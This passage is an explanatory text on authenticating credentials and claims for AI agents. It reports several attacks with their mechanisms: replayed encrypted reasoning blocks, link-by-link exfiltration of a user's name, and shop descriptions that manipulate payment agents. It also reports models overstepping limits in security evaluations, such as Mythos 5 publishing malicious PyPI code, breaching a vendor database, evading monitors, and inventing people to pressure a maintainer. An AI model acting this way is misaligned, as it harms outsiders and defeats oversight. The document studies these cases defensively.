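2. The supplier's software writes the invoice as a record $m$ with fixed fields, such as the invoice number, amount and bank account.
3. It computes the tag $t = \text{MAC}_k(m)$ and sends $m$ and $t$ together.
4. The company's software computes $\text{MAC}_k(m)$ from the record it received and rejects the invoice if the result differs from $t$.

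If a fraudster changes one digit of the account number on an invoice, its HMAC-SHA256 tag no longer matches. The tag is 256 bits long, so a guess at the new one has about a 1 in $2^{256}$ chance of being right. Someone who intercepts an invoice learns only its tag, which, unlike a stolen password, doesn't help them forge another invoice.

The company holds the same key as the supplier and could have produced the tag itself, so the tag cannot settle a dispute between them about who wrote the invoice. A *digital signature* solves this with two keys. The supplier signs with a private key that it never shares, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key, which cannot produce signatures. But the company needs a trustworthy copy of the public key. If it accepts a key that arrives with the invoice, a fraudster can send their own key and a signature that matches it.

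Both methods need ordinary code, because a language model cannot reliably check a tag by reading it and might believe a claim in an email that the signature has already passed verification.

### What a credential has to establish

A tag or signature is a *credential*, meaning evidence that the recipient should act on a request. For a payment, it has to establish five things.

| Property | Question for the invoice assistant's code | Attack if nobody checks |
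|---|---|---|
| Origin | Does the signature match the public key on file for this supplier? | A fraudster signs with their own key |
| Integrity | Does the signature cover every field that affects the payment? | A fraudster changes the account number, which the supplier left unsigned |
| Binding | Does the signed record name this company, this invoice and this action? | A fraudster attaches a real approval to a different payment |
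| Freshness | Is the record still in date, and is this its first use? | A fraudster sends a paid invoice again |
| Authority | May this signer ask for this action and this amount? | A real supplier's delivery clerk redirects its payments |

Cryptography establishes a message's origin and integrity, but the designer has to provide binding, freshness and authority. An attacker who lacks the key will look for whichever of these the designer forgot. For binding, the signed record has to include the company, invoice and action. For freshness, it needs an expiry time and a *nonce*, a number used only once, and the company has to remember which nonces it has accepted. Authority comes from the company's own list of what each signer may request.

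### Encrypted reasoning blocks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all left out some of these checks when protecting their models' hidden reasoning. A model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task, but the companies do not want customers to read it and prefer not to store it for every conversation. Their servers therefore send it to the customer's software in an encrypted block, which the software returns with the next request. An authentication code in the block stops customers from editing it.

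In *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (May 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green reported that changing any of the protected data in a block of encrypted reasoning produced an error, but that the server accepted an unchanged block in a different conversation or even a different account. Green inferred that each provider probably used one key for all users. In one test, he took a block in which a model had reasoned about a social security number and replayed it in a new conversation on another account, and the model revealed the same number. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the report. Anthropic saw no security implications, though it considered warning developers to be careful.

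In August, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that many blocks also worked across models from the same provider. The strongest models refuse to reveal their reasoning, but weaker ones are easier to persuade, so the researchers gave a weaker model a block from a stronger one and got it to write out the contents. They tested this on 120 programming problems per model. According to their summary of the work, the recovered text typically had the same number of tokens as the provider had billed for the original reasoning, and this was true for all three providers.

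Panfilov and colleagues also decoded other people's encrypted blocks, which developers often publish in records of their agents' sessions without knowing what the blocks contain. The researchers decoded 315,320 blocks from 6,708 public sessions and recovered 182 credentials, including passwords and access keys. Some of the sensitive items did not appear in the visible conversation, possibly because the developers had removed them from the text they could read.

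An attacker could also use a block to give a model instructions. Panfilov and colleagues got one model to reason about an instruction to upload presentation files to an outside server, then saved the encrypted block. They inserted it into an unrelated conversation in which the user wanted a script for adding a slide. The model treated the block as its own earlier thinking and wrote a script that also uploaded the presentation. The attacker did not have to imitate a model's style, as someone forging reasoning in an email would, because a model had produced this reasoning. The attacker also did not need the key, because the provider's server would encrypt and authenticate whatever the first model had been led to think.

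The blocks had origin and integrity but lacked binding and freshness. One solution is to include the user, the conversation and the preceding reasoning in the data that the authentication code covers. Panfilov and colleagues propose a chain for this. If $r_n$ is the reasoning in block $n$, the next block also carries

$$c_{n+1} = H(\text{user} \parallel \text{session} \parallel H(r_n \parallel \text{salt}_2) \parallel \text{salt}_1),$$

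where $H$ is a cryptographic hash, $\parallel$ joins pieces of data and the salts are extra values mixed into the hash. A block moved to another account or conversation no longer fits the chain, so the server rejects it.

Strict binding can also reject honest requests. Users branch a conversation, shorten a long one, or switch to a cheaper model halfway through, and each change alters what comes before a block. Panfilov and colleagues therefore suggest checking only that the surviving blocks are in the right order. They accept that somebody could still replay a whole conversation from the start, but that is harder than copying a single block.

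After Panfilov and colleagues told the providers about the attacks, the providers tightened their checks and the attacks stopped working. For example, they made a block valid only in its own conversation and for the model that produced it. This stops outsiders from moving blocks between conversations or models, but it does not make the reasoning inside them safe. If a malicious web page influences a model's reasoning during a conversation, the server will correctly authenticate that reasoning when it is sent back in the same conversation.

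### Tracking where data came from

Most suppliers will not sign their invoices, but the company still knows that the text arrived through the email tool. The *provenance* of a piece of data or an instruction is a record of where it came from, kept outside the attacker's reach. A role label is a simple kind of provenance, but it applies only to a whole message. When the model reads an email and then requests a payment, the request doesn't show whether the account number came from the email or from the company's supplier register.

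CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps track of each value separately. Its name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", and *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains how it works. It builds on an earlier idea of Simon Willison's, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. For the invoice assistant, the steps would be:

1. A planning model sees the manager's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program for finding the invoices and paying them.
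2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a detail from an email, the interpreter gives the email to a second model that has no tools. This model returns the amount or the account number.
4. The interpreter stores each detail with a tag that records its source.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the company's rules and blocks the call if they do not allow it.

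An injected instruction can fool the second model, but it cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model never sees it. Willison's separation of the two models already provides this protection, but the email can still supply a false account number for a payment the program was going to make anyway. CaMeL's tags let the company add a rule that account numbers may come only from the supplier register, and the interpreter enforces it regardless of what the email says.

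*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that CaMeL reported strong results on the AgentDojo benchmark. So did FIDES, a related system that labels data by how secret and how trustworthy it is, as described in *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). The protection somewhat reduces the ability to complete tasks. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, put the loss for CaMeL at several percentage points.

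Part of the drawback is that honest requests can have the wrong provenance. If a supplier has changed banks and says so by email, the new account number has the same tag as a fraudster's, so CaMeL has to block both or let both through. The company needs another source for the number, such as a signed request or a call to a telephone number on file. Some details, including the amount, have to come from the invoice itself, so the rules should compare them with a purchase order.

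Restricting an agent's network access, another common defence, does not distinguish between sources. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an injected instruction can still make it send stolen data in an ordinary-looking message. CaMeL can block that message because the data in it has the wrong tag, while letting the agent send other mail.

The tags protect only against influences that the interpreter tracks. *The LLMbda Calculus* identifies a gap in how CaMeL handles choices. Suppose the program marks an invoice as "no review needed" and changes this only if the email mentions a dispute. A fraudster can leave out any mention of a dispute. The program then never changes the value, and the interpreter never tags it as coming from the email, even though the fraudster determined it. CaMeL also has no mathematical proof that its tracking catches every such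 influence.

Several projects extend or repair the design. *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends replacing the restricted Python in which the planning model writes its programs, because Python's errors and flexible types make data hard to track. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to check plans before they run. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to groups of agents that pass work to one another.

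All these systems treat the user's own request as trustworthy, so a supplier's message that the manager pastes into the chat can still influence the program.

### Limiting which web pages an agent may open

A provenance rule can also be simple. Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can remember facts about its user and open web pages with a tool called web_fetch. This combination is risky because a web address can carry information. A malicious page could ask Claude to add the user's name to the end of an address and open it, and the site's owner would then find the name in the server's records.

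Anthropic prevented this by restricting where addresses could come from. Willison explains that the tool was supposed to open only addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. Ordinary code enforced the restriction, so the tool would not open an address that the model had put together itself, however the model had been prompted.

In July 2026 Willison described a gap that Ayush Paul had found. The tool also accepted links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site that told AI assistants to identify their user by browsing an alphabetical list. The first page had a link for each letter, and each link led to another page of letters. Claude spelled out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links one at a time, which let Paul recover them.

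Every address in the attack came from a source the rule allowed, but Claude's choice between them carried the information. Choosing one of $n$ links can reveal up to $\log_2 n$ bits, or about 4.7 bits for one of 26 letters, and a site can offer any number of choices. This resembles the gap in CaMeL, where private or untrusted data also affects a choice without appearing in the result.

Anthropic said it had already identified the problem internally. It fixed the problem by no longer letting the tool follow links from the pages it fetches. As a result, Claude can browse from page to page with this tool only if the user or the search tool supplies each address. Some information may still leak, because choosing between search results also reveals a little, but an attacker would have to control several of the results to learn much.

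### Signed payment mandates

Agents that shop for people combine signatures with rules about what the agent may do. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a public standard for this. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every model and agent as a potential attacker.

AP2 relies on *mandates*, which are signed records of what a user has authorised. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines one mandate for the purchase and another for the payment. When the user is present, a purchase goes roughly like this:

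1. The agent puts together a basket, and the shop signs a record of the items and prices.
2. The agent prepares both mandates, each containing a hash of the shop's signed record.
3. A trusted screen, which must not use a language model, shows the mandates to the user and gets their approval and a signature.
4. The shop checks the purchase mandate, while the company that holds the user's card details checks the payment mandate. All these checks have to run in ordinary code.

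The hash binds the payment mandate to its basket. If an attacker attaches a mandate for a pair of shoes to a basket containing a laptop, the hashes differ and the payment fails.

A user can also let the agent shop unattended by signing "open" mandates in advance. These set limits, such as the maximum price and the permitted sellers. They also specify the agent's public key, so that a thief who copies the mandates cannot use them without the agent's private key. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs "closed" mandates for that basket, and the other parties check that the purchase is within the user's limits. AP2 recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows.

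Protection against repeated use is less strict. AP2 tells the agent not to sign a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first was rejected. Payment companies may refuse overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to. If they accept them, the limit depends on the agent's own software. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) addressed replay and binding failures in AP2 before version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences against replay.

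Other payment organisations are working on the same problem. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that sets login standards, began developing standards for purchases by agents, using contributions from Google and Mastercard. EMVCo, which works on card payment standards, is developing a way for the parties to a payment to see what the consumer authorised an agent to do, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

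### Valid signatures on bad purchases

A mandate shows what the user or agent signed, but not why the agent chose it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested AP2 with prompt injections and concluded that correct cryptography does not make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about AP2 version 0.2. They listed 48 threats and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment. No complete public deployment was available, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight.

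Louck and colleagues measured how often a dishonest shop could manipulate an agent through its product descriptions. They used AP2's unmodified sample software with small Gemini models.

| What the product description did | Successful attacks | Evidence left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agent to look up another user's payment methods | 90% of 50 | The lookup names the wrong user |
| Told the agent to alter the basket | 56% of 50 | The basket differs from the shop's listing |
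| Stated that a dearer product had replaced the cheaper one, or made a similar claim | 73.3% of 90 | None |

The first two rates come from the last of three rounds of rewording. The same attacks succeeded 32% and 14% of the time in the first round, so the results show what a persistent attacker can achieve rather than what an average one would. The third attack used a newer Gemini model.

No signature could have prevented the agent from looking up another user's payment methods, because that lookup happens before any mandate exists. Louck and colleagues propose having the agent send only its session number and letting the server work out which user is logged in, so that the agent no longer chooses the user.

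Limits in the mandate stop some altered baskets. Louck and colleagues applied AP2's checks to manipulated purchases by 27 models. A list of permitted sellers rejected all 634 purchases that redirected the payment, and a price limit set at the advertised price rejected all 534 that raised it. But the price limit accepted all 597 purchases with an unwanted extra item, because the total had not changed. Comparing the basket with a saved copy of the shop's listing catches these purchases. The sample software for users who are present included no limits, so developers who start from it have to add them.

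The third attack passes all these comparisons. The agent buys a real product at its advertised price, the user approves it, and all the signatures are valid. Only the reason for the choice is false. The description contains no instruction, so training a model to ignore injected commands may not help. The attack worked between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time on 17 Google models, 41.1% of the time on GPT-5.5, and 1.2% of the time on Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 often asked the shop whether the cheaper product was available, or declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive one.

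The way the claim reached the model also mattered. Google's consumer assistant recommended the cheaper product in all eight trials when Louck and colleagues pasted in the most effective sentence, but the more expensive one in all 12 trials when it read the same sentence on a web page. The assistant was apparently more careful with text from its user than with text from a stranger, which is the opposite of how a shopping agent should behave.

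The records contain no evidence of the third attack, so Louck and colleagues use price instead. Their rule requires the user to confirm any purchase that costs more than the cheapest product meeting the request, unless the user has set a budget. It flagged all 68 successful attacks tested. It also interrupted all 16 honest requests for a more expensive product that set no budget, but none of the 8 that set one. A shop can avoid the rule by promoting a bad product at the lowest price, and the confirmation does nothing if the user approves it without reading.

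The invoice assistant has the same weakness even if every supplier signs its invoices. A signature proves that the supplier's key signed the invoice, but the supplier may still be charging for goods that nobody ordered. Comparing the invoice with a purchase order catches this only if the order is independent of the supplier. If another of the company's agents wrote the order after reading the supplier's product page, the two will match, and both may come from the same false claim.

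## Claims about identity, purpose and circumstances

An AI provider that gets a request from a stranger often has nothing to compare it with, whereas a company that receives an invoice can at least check it against its own purchase orders. Suppose a user asks a model for an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw. Penetration testers, who break into systems at the owner's request, need exploits, and so do criminals. The model may have to tell them apart using only what the user types, such as "I am a professional", "the owner authorised this" or "this is only a test".

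Anyone can type a claim about who they are or why they are asking. If every attacker includes one, its likelihood ratio in favour of honesty cannot be higher than 1. It may well be lower, because honest users often don't think to explain a request, while an attacker who has just been refused will. (Claims that ask a model to be more careful are different, since fewer people gain by faking them.) False claims are also a problem in biology. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* points out that developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and Anthropic says bad actors use this overlap to pass off dangerous requests as ordinary research.

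A claim becomes useful when somebody other than the claimant can confirm it.

| Claim | What could confirm it | What would still be unknown |
|---|---|---|
| "I am a security professional" | An identity document that matches an entry in a certification directory | Whether this particular job is legitimate |
| "The owner authorised this test" | The owner, through a contact the tester did not supply | Whether the tester will stay within the agreed limits |
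| "This is for research" | A record of past work, and conduct afterwards | What the user will do with the answer |
| "This is only a test" | Whoever controls the network, by checking what the model can reach | Whether somebody later changes the set-up |

Purpose is the hardest claim to confirm because it concerns what the user does after getting the answer. A certificate can show that someone passed a penetration testing exam, but that person could still break into a former employer's network.

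### Spies who claimed to be testers

In 2025, spies got past Claude's safeguards partly by lying about who they were and why they wanted its help. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the operators posed as a cybersecurity firm conducting defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80–90% of the operation by itself, against about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

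Claude could not check either part of the claim: that the operators were a security firm, or that the targets wanted the tests. Any of the 30 organisations could have denied ordering a test, but none of them was part of the conversation. Even proof of the operators' identity would not have been enough, because a real security firm also needs each target's permission. The same story covered every target, so it took the operators almost no effort per target.

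### "This is only a test"

The spies lied. In 2026 a similar claim did damage even though the people who made it thought it was true.

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a secret. An outside partner built several such exercises for Anthropic. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In September it added a fourth incident and a much longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

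Claude Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It was trying to break into a fictional company when it found credentials that gave it access to the real internet. It then read that someone at the fictional company regularly installed a software package whose name was still free on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model registered the name and published malicious code under it, which fifteen real machines installed. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that examine new packages in isolation. But one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database.

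The model's written reasoning generally described all this as a simulation. In July Anthropic took those statements largely at face value, which it now regrets. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence on its own, the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only 1% of its actions. For instance, it interpreted the security scanners as scripted actors in the exercise.

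Researchers also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Its claim that this was a simulation may therefore have been more an excuse than a reason for continuing. The model dropped its original route only when a line of output stated explicitly that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated place to publish instead.

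Claude Opus 4.7 never relied on that excuse. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because their names were nearly the same and the network allowed the connection. The table shows how often it acted against the company in replays, including harmless steps such as reading public pages.

| What the researchers added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
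|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A domain record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A banner on the company's system denying permission | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the model lacked permission made a difference, while evidence that the company was real did not, because the model already had that information. A designer can supply information about permission in advance, but none of the four prompts had stated which systems were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers reminded it of its scope immediately before an action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

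The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

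Nobody had told these agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that it was acting against real people (technical report, quoted in Willison 2026). Willison found the attacks unsurprising, given the open network and missing filters. The agents were in a test, but the maintainer was a real person, so even an accurate "this is a test" doesn't establish that nobody can get hurt.

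### Why the claim is a poor reason to relax

A model usually cannot tell whether it is in a simulation, because a good enough simulation would produce the same evidence as the real world. A model that suspects a simulation can treat any real certificate or working payment page as evidence that the designers were thorough. An internal Anthropic research model used about 50,000 tokens testing whether its internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a sealed replica. When researchers replayed that stretch, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

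Wrongly continuing also costs far more than wrongly stopping. Suppose that stopping a genuine exercise wastes $100 of testing, and that attacking a real company does $1 million of damage. By the threshold rule, the model should continue only if the odds that its target is simulated exceed 10,000 to 1. A sincere statement from the evaluator might justify such odds at the start, since most exercises are presumably offline, but not after the model has found strong evidence that it's on the public internet.

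The same claim can also stop a monitor from flagging a model's actions. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors over the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%.

Training may have made models too quick to accept the claim that an environment is fake. Many training tasks use imitation websites, and in about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that the site was a mock-up. In one episode it paid with a colleague's credit card. The habit is hard to spot because the model was right about the mock-up. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, were lower but still high, at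 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was fake. Since it was fake, Anthropic is unsure how far the result applies to the real world.

An evaluator can avoid relying on the claim by enforcing it in code. If the network blocks everything except a list of practice machines, the model can attack anything it reaches, whether or not it believes the claim. Anthropic thinks that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. Giving the model a way to end the task also helps. The internal research model began looking elsewhere after its assigned target shut down. In replays where it was allowed to end the task, it always did so within four turns of discovering the shutdown. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its impossible exercise eight times, but the exit command didn't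 work.

### Verified access

Claims about users are harder to make true in code, so AI companies have started to check some of them. OpenAI introduced automated identity checks for security work in February 2026 and later added tiers for people willing to prove more, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Each tier relaxes restrictions on security work but not on biology, and none permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass destruction of data.

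| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
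| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Individuals show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, a testing firm needs one proof in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof instead needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive-security certifications, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the last 12 months.

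Anthropic wants links to sources it can check independently. It usually rejects LinkedIn profiles and screenshots, which is sensible because applicants can create those themselves. Applicants could also use a language model to write a convincing redacted test report in minutes, so the certifications and the year-old registration are probably stronger evidence.

An in-house testing team has to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but the published rules don't require the team to submit the approvals, so this important fact remains a claim. Unlike the spies' story, it comes from a named organisation that can lose its access if it lies. In signalling theory, this is a conventional signal with a punishment for lying.

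OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work and is open to adults and organisations, while Daybreak Red covers more advanced testing and takes applications only from organisations. OpenAI requires more proof for stronger models. Blue is enough to reduce refusals with GPT-6 Sol, but GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires a separate approval on top of Red. Even approved users have the normal restrictions until they switch Daybreak on for a request.

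In biology, the checks focus on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks organisations to describe themselves and what they intend to do. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, only eligible institutions doing legitimate research can use GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* takes only selected institutions that have service agreements with OpenAI, and it considers their biosafety and security controls. Anthropic uses a similar check for its subscription plan for scientists. The applicant must be a principal investigator, the head of a research group, at an academic or nonprofit institution. The investigator can then add other members of the lab, so Anthropic relies on the investigator to vouch for them.

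### What a false identity costs

These checks deter impostors only if passing them dishonestly is expensive, and verifying a fake account by phone is cheap. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which University of Cambridge researchers maintain, tracks the price of text-message verification for fake accounts. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom.

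Document checks vary more in strength. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported passing a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check with a picture of a fake ID from a website that charged $15. Asking for the physical document and a live selfie should stop anyone who has only a picture, but not someone with a good physical forgery or a paid accomplice.

In the Mythos 5 incident, an AI agent also ran into such checks. It needed an email address to register on PyPI, and many email providers required a phone number. The agent spent much of the next 260 actions looking for a number and tried to find cryptocurrency to pay for it. This failed, but it eventually found a free disposable email service that didn't require a phone number and that PyPI had not blocked. AISI's agents opened several GitHub accounts for their invented people.

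The price of an identity also determines what a ban is worth. Suppose a replacement account costs $a$ and each abusive request has a probability $d$ of getting the account banned. An account then lasts $1/d$ requests on average, so bans add

$$a \times d$$

to the cost of each request. At 26 cents an account and a 10% chance of a ban, that is 2.6 cents. If it took $2,000 to set up a company that could pass the checks, the same ban would add $200. Better detection helps, but even certain detection adds only 26 cents a request when accounts are that cheap, and the attacker still gets whatever the model revealed before the ban.

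A *deposit* can make a ban costly for someone who has no reputation to lose. The user pays a sum up front and forfeits it for proven abuse. Honest users get their money back, so the deposit costs them little unless the provider wrongly accuses them. By the formula for spot checks, a provider that catches a quarter of abuse needs a deposit of more than three times what the abuser gains. That might deter a petty fraudster, but a state-sponsored spy would regard almost any deposit as a normal expense, and an amount high enough to matter would exclude most independent researchers. The published requirements of the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes do not include a deposit.

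Both companies require some form of payment. Anthropic excludes its free plan, and individual Daybreak users need a paid plan. A subscription costs honest and dishonest users the same, so it separates them poorly, as the email puzzles do. OpenAI says that a purchase or contract alone does not guarantee access.

An established history is harder to acquire quickly. An attacker who needs a year-old business registration, or a bug bounty programme (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) that has run for 12 months, must either wait or take over an existing firm. A patient attacker can let several shell companies age at once, so requiring such a history mainly slows down people who want to replace an identity after a ban.

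A provider can also look for behaviour that contradicts a claim. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that in 2026 Anthropic blocked several users whose activity resembled bioweapons research. They had bypassed its geographic restrictions and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic does not know whether they were trying to make a weapon. The concealment is better evidence than anything they might have typed about themselves, but it isn't conclusive, because an honest scientist in a blocked country also has a reason to hide their location.

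### Stolen accounts and insiders

An attacker who cannot pass verification can instead steal a verified account. OpenAI therefore requires individual Daybreak users to sign in with a physical security key whose secret nobody can copy to another device. Passkeys on a phone or in a password manager do not qualify. A user who loses every sign-in method must use a recovery key and wait 48 hours. Support staff cannot bypass these requirements, so a thief cannot talk them into handing over the account.

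Organisations also use API keys, secret strings that give software access to an account. Anthropic's Defense Access requires organisations to replace them at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From December 15, 2026, it will not allow long-lived keys. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from listed network addresses.

None of these checks stops an insider, who has a verified identity, valid credentials and access to the right building. Anthropic requires background checks for its two higher tiers and limits access to people on the team named in the application. If a firm exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose access until it's back within the limit. Smaller teams give an attacker fewer people to bribe and make it easier to trace misuse to an individual. Any further protection depends on monitoring what people do, which is why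 Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data.

An agent can also misbehave inside a verified account. AISI was as well verified as any user could be, and the developers let it test their models with filters disabled, but the models themselves were still a source of risk. Verification does not prevent prompt injection either, so an approved tester's agent may carry out an injected instruction with the tester's reduced restrictions. Organisations should therefore keep approved accounts for the tasks that need them and use ordinary accounts for reading mail and browsing.

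### What honest users pay

Techzine reports that Anthropic may store a scan of a consumer's ID, a photo or video, and a template of the face's geometry, which some jurisdictions treat as biometric data. Users cannot change their face after a leak as they can a password. Security researchers also have to let the provider keep records of their work, which may describe unfixed flaws.

Some honest users cannot qualify however much they disclose. OpenAI excludes under-18s and people in some regions, and independent researchers cannot apply for either company's higher tiers. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologised, but they had to apply again with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

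Delay matters most in security, where a defender may need help during an attack. Critics argue that the rules slow down defenders but not criminals, who don't apply for permission. SecurityBrief quotes Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode: "attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI". Lambert was welcoming ArmorCode's own admission to Anthropic's programme, so this is an argument for letting more defenders in, and it comes from a company that sells to them. The argument is strongest where attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. Where they can't, making a defender wait two weeks may be justified if the checks deny the model to everybody who would fail them.

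Supporters of verification can cite Anthropic's withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Techzine, when the United States barred foreign users from the two models, Anthropic had no immediate way to tell who was foreign, so it withdrew both from everyone. OpenAI has tried to address the complaint about exclusion with funding. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* describes access, training and technical help for local governments, nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software, though the more sensitive capabilities still require extra verification.

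Providers can also ask fewer people to prove their claims. OpenAI admits that its standard biology safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that, in the company's tests, better filters diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model. Letting someone ask about a blood test without having to look like a doctor is better than verifying them, as long as the new filters still catch dangerous requests.

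Another approach is to give customers finished work instead of access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that scans a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer never gives Mythos 5 instructions, so cannot ask it for an exploit, which makes their stated purpose much less important. But a list of unfixed flaws is also useful to an attacker. The service is meant for code the customer owns, but anyone can submit a copy of open-source software.

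## Approval by a person or by a second model

Even a verified user may run an agent that proposes something harmful, so many systems require a person to approve each risky action. An attacker can't forge that person's click by writing an email, but doesn't need to if the person would approve the harmful action anyway. A click shows only that somebody with access to the screen pressed the button. It is evidence that the action is safe only to the extent that the same person would have refused a dangerous one.

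Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a useful case because Anthropic has measured both human approval and an automated replacement for it. In manual mode, the agent asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, which can mean hundreds of prompts a day. In *auto mode*, launched on March 24, 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*), a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

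### How much a click shows

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, which suggests that they read plans more closely than prompts. (It doesn't show that they would notice an attack in a plan, since a developer may reject one simply because they prefer another approach.)

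Anthropic also tested whether people block dangerous commands. It paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research company, to take part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it did no harm. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

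These numbers give a rough likelihood ratio for a click. If people approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, their approval multiplies the odds that a command is safe by only 1.12. The $88,000 invoice needed odds of 20,000 to 1, so the other evidence would have to establish odds of about 17,800 to 1 before the click. Approval by auto mode, which blocks 0.4% of safe actions in everyday use, multiplies the odds by about 9. Both ratios combine figures from different settings, so they show only roughly how large the difference is.

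Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that won the comparison. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although they knew they were being evaluated. Each saw only one dangerous command, which was obvious, so the result may not hold for subtle ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers blocked. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how well developers protect their own projects, but these problems are unlikely to explain all of a gap of almost 800 commands.

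### Approval fatigue

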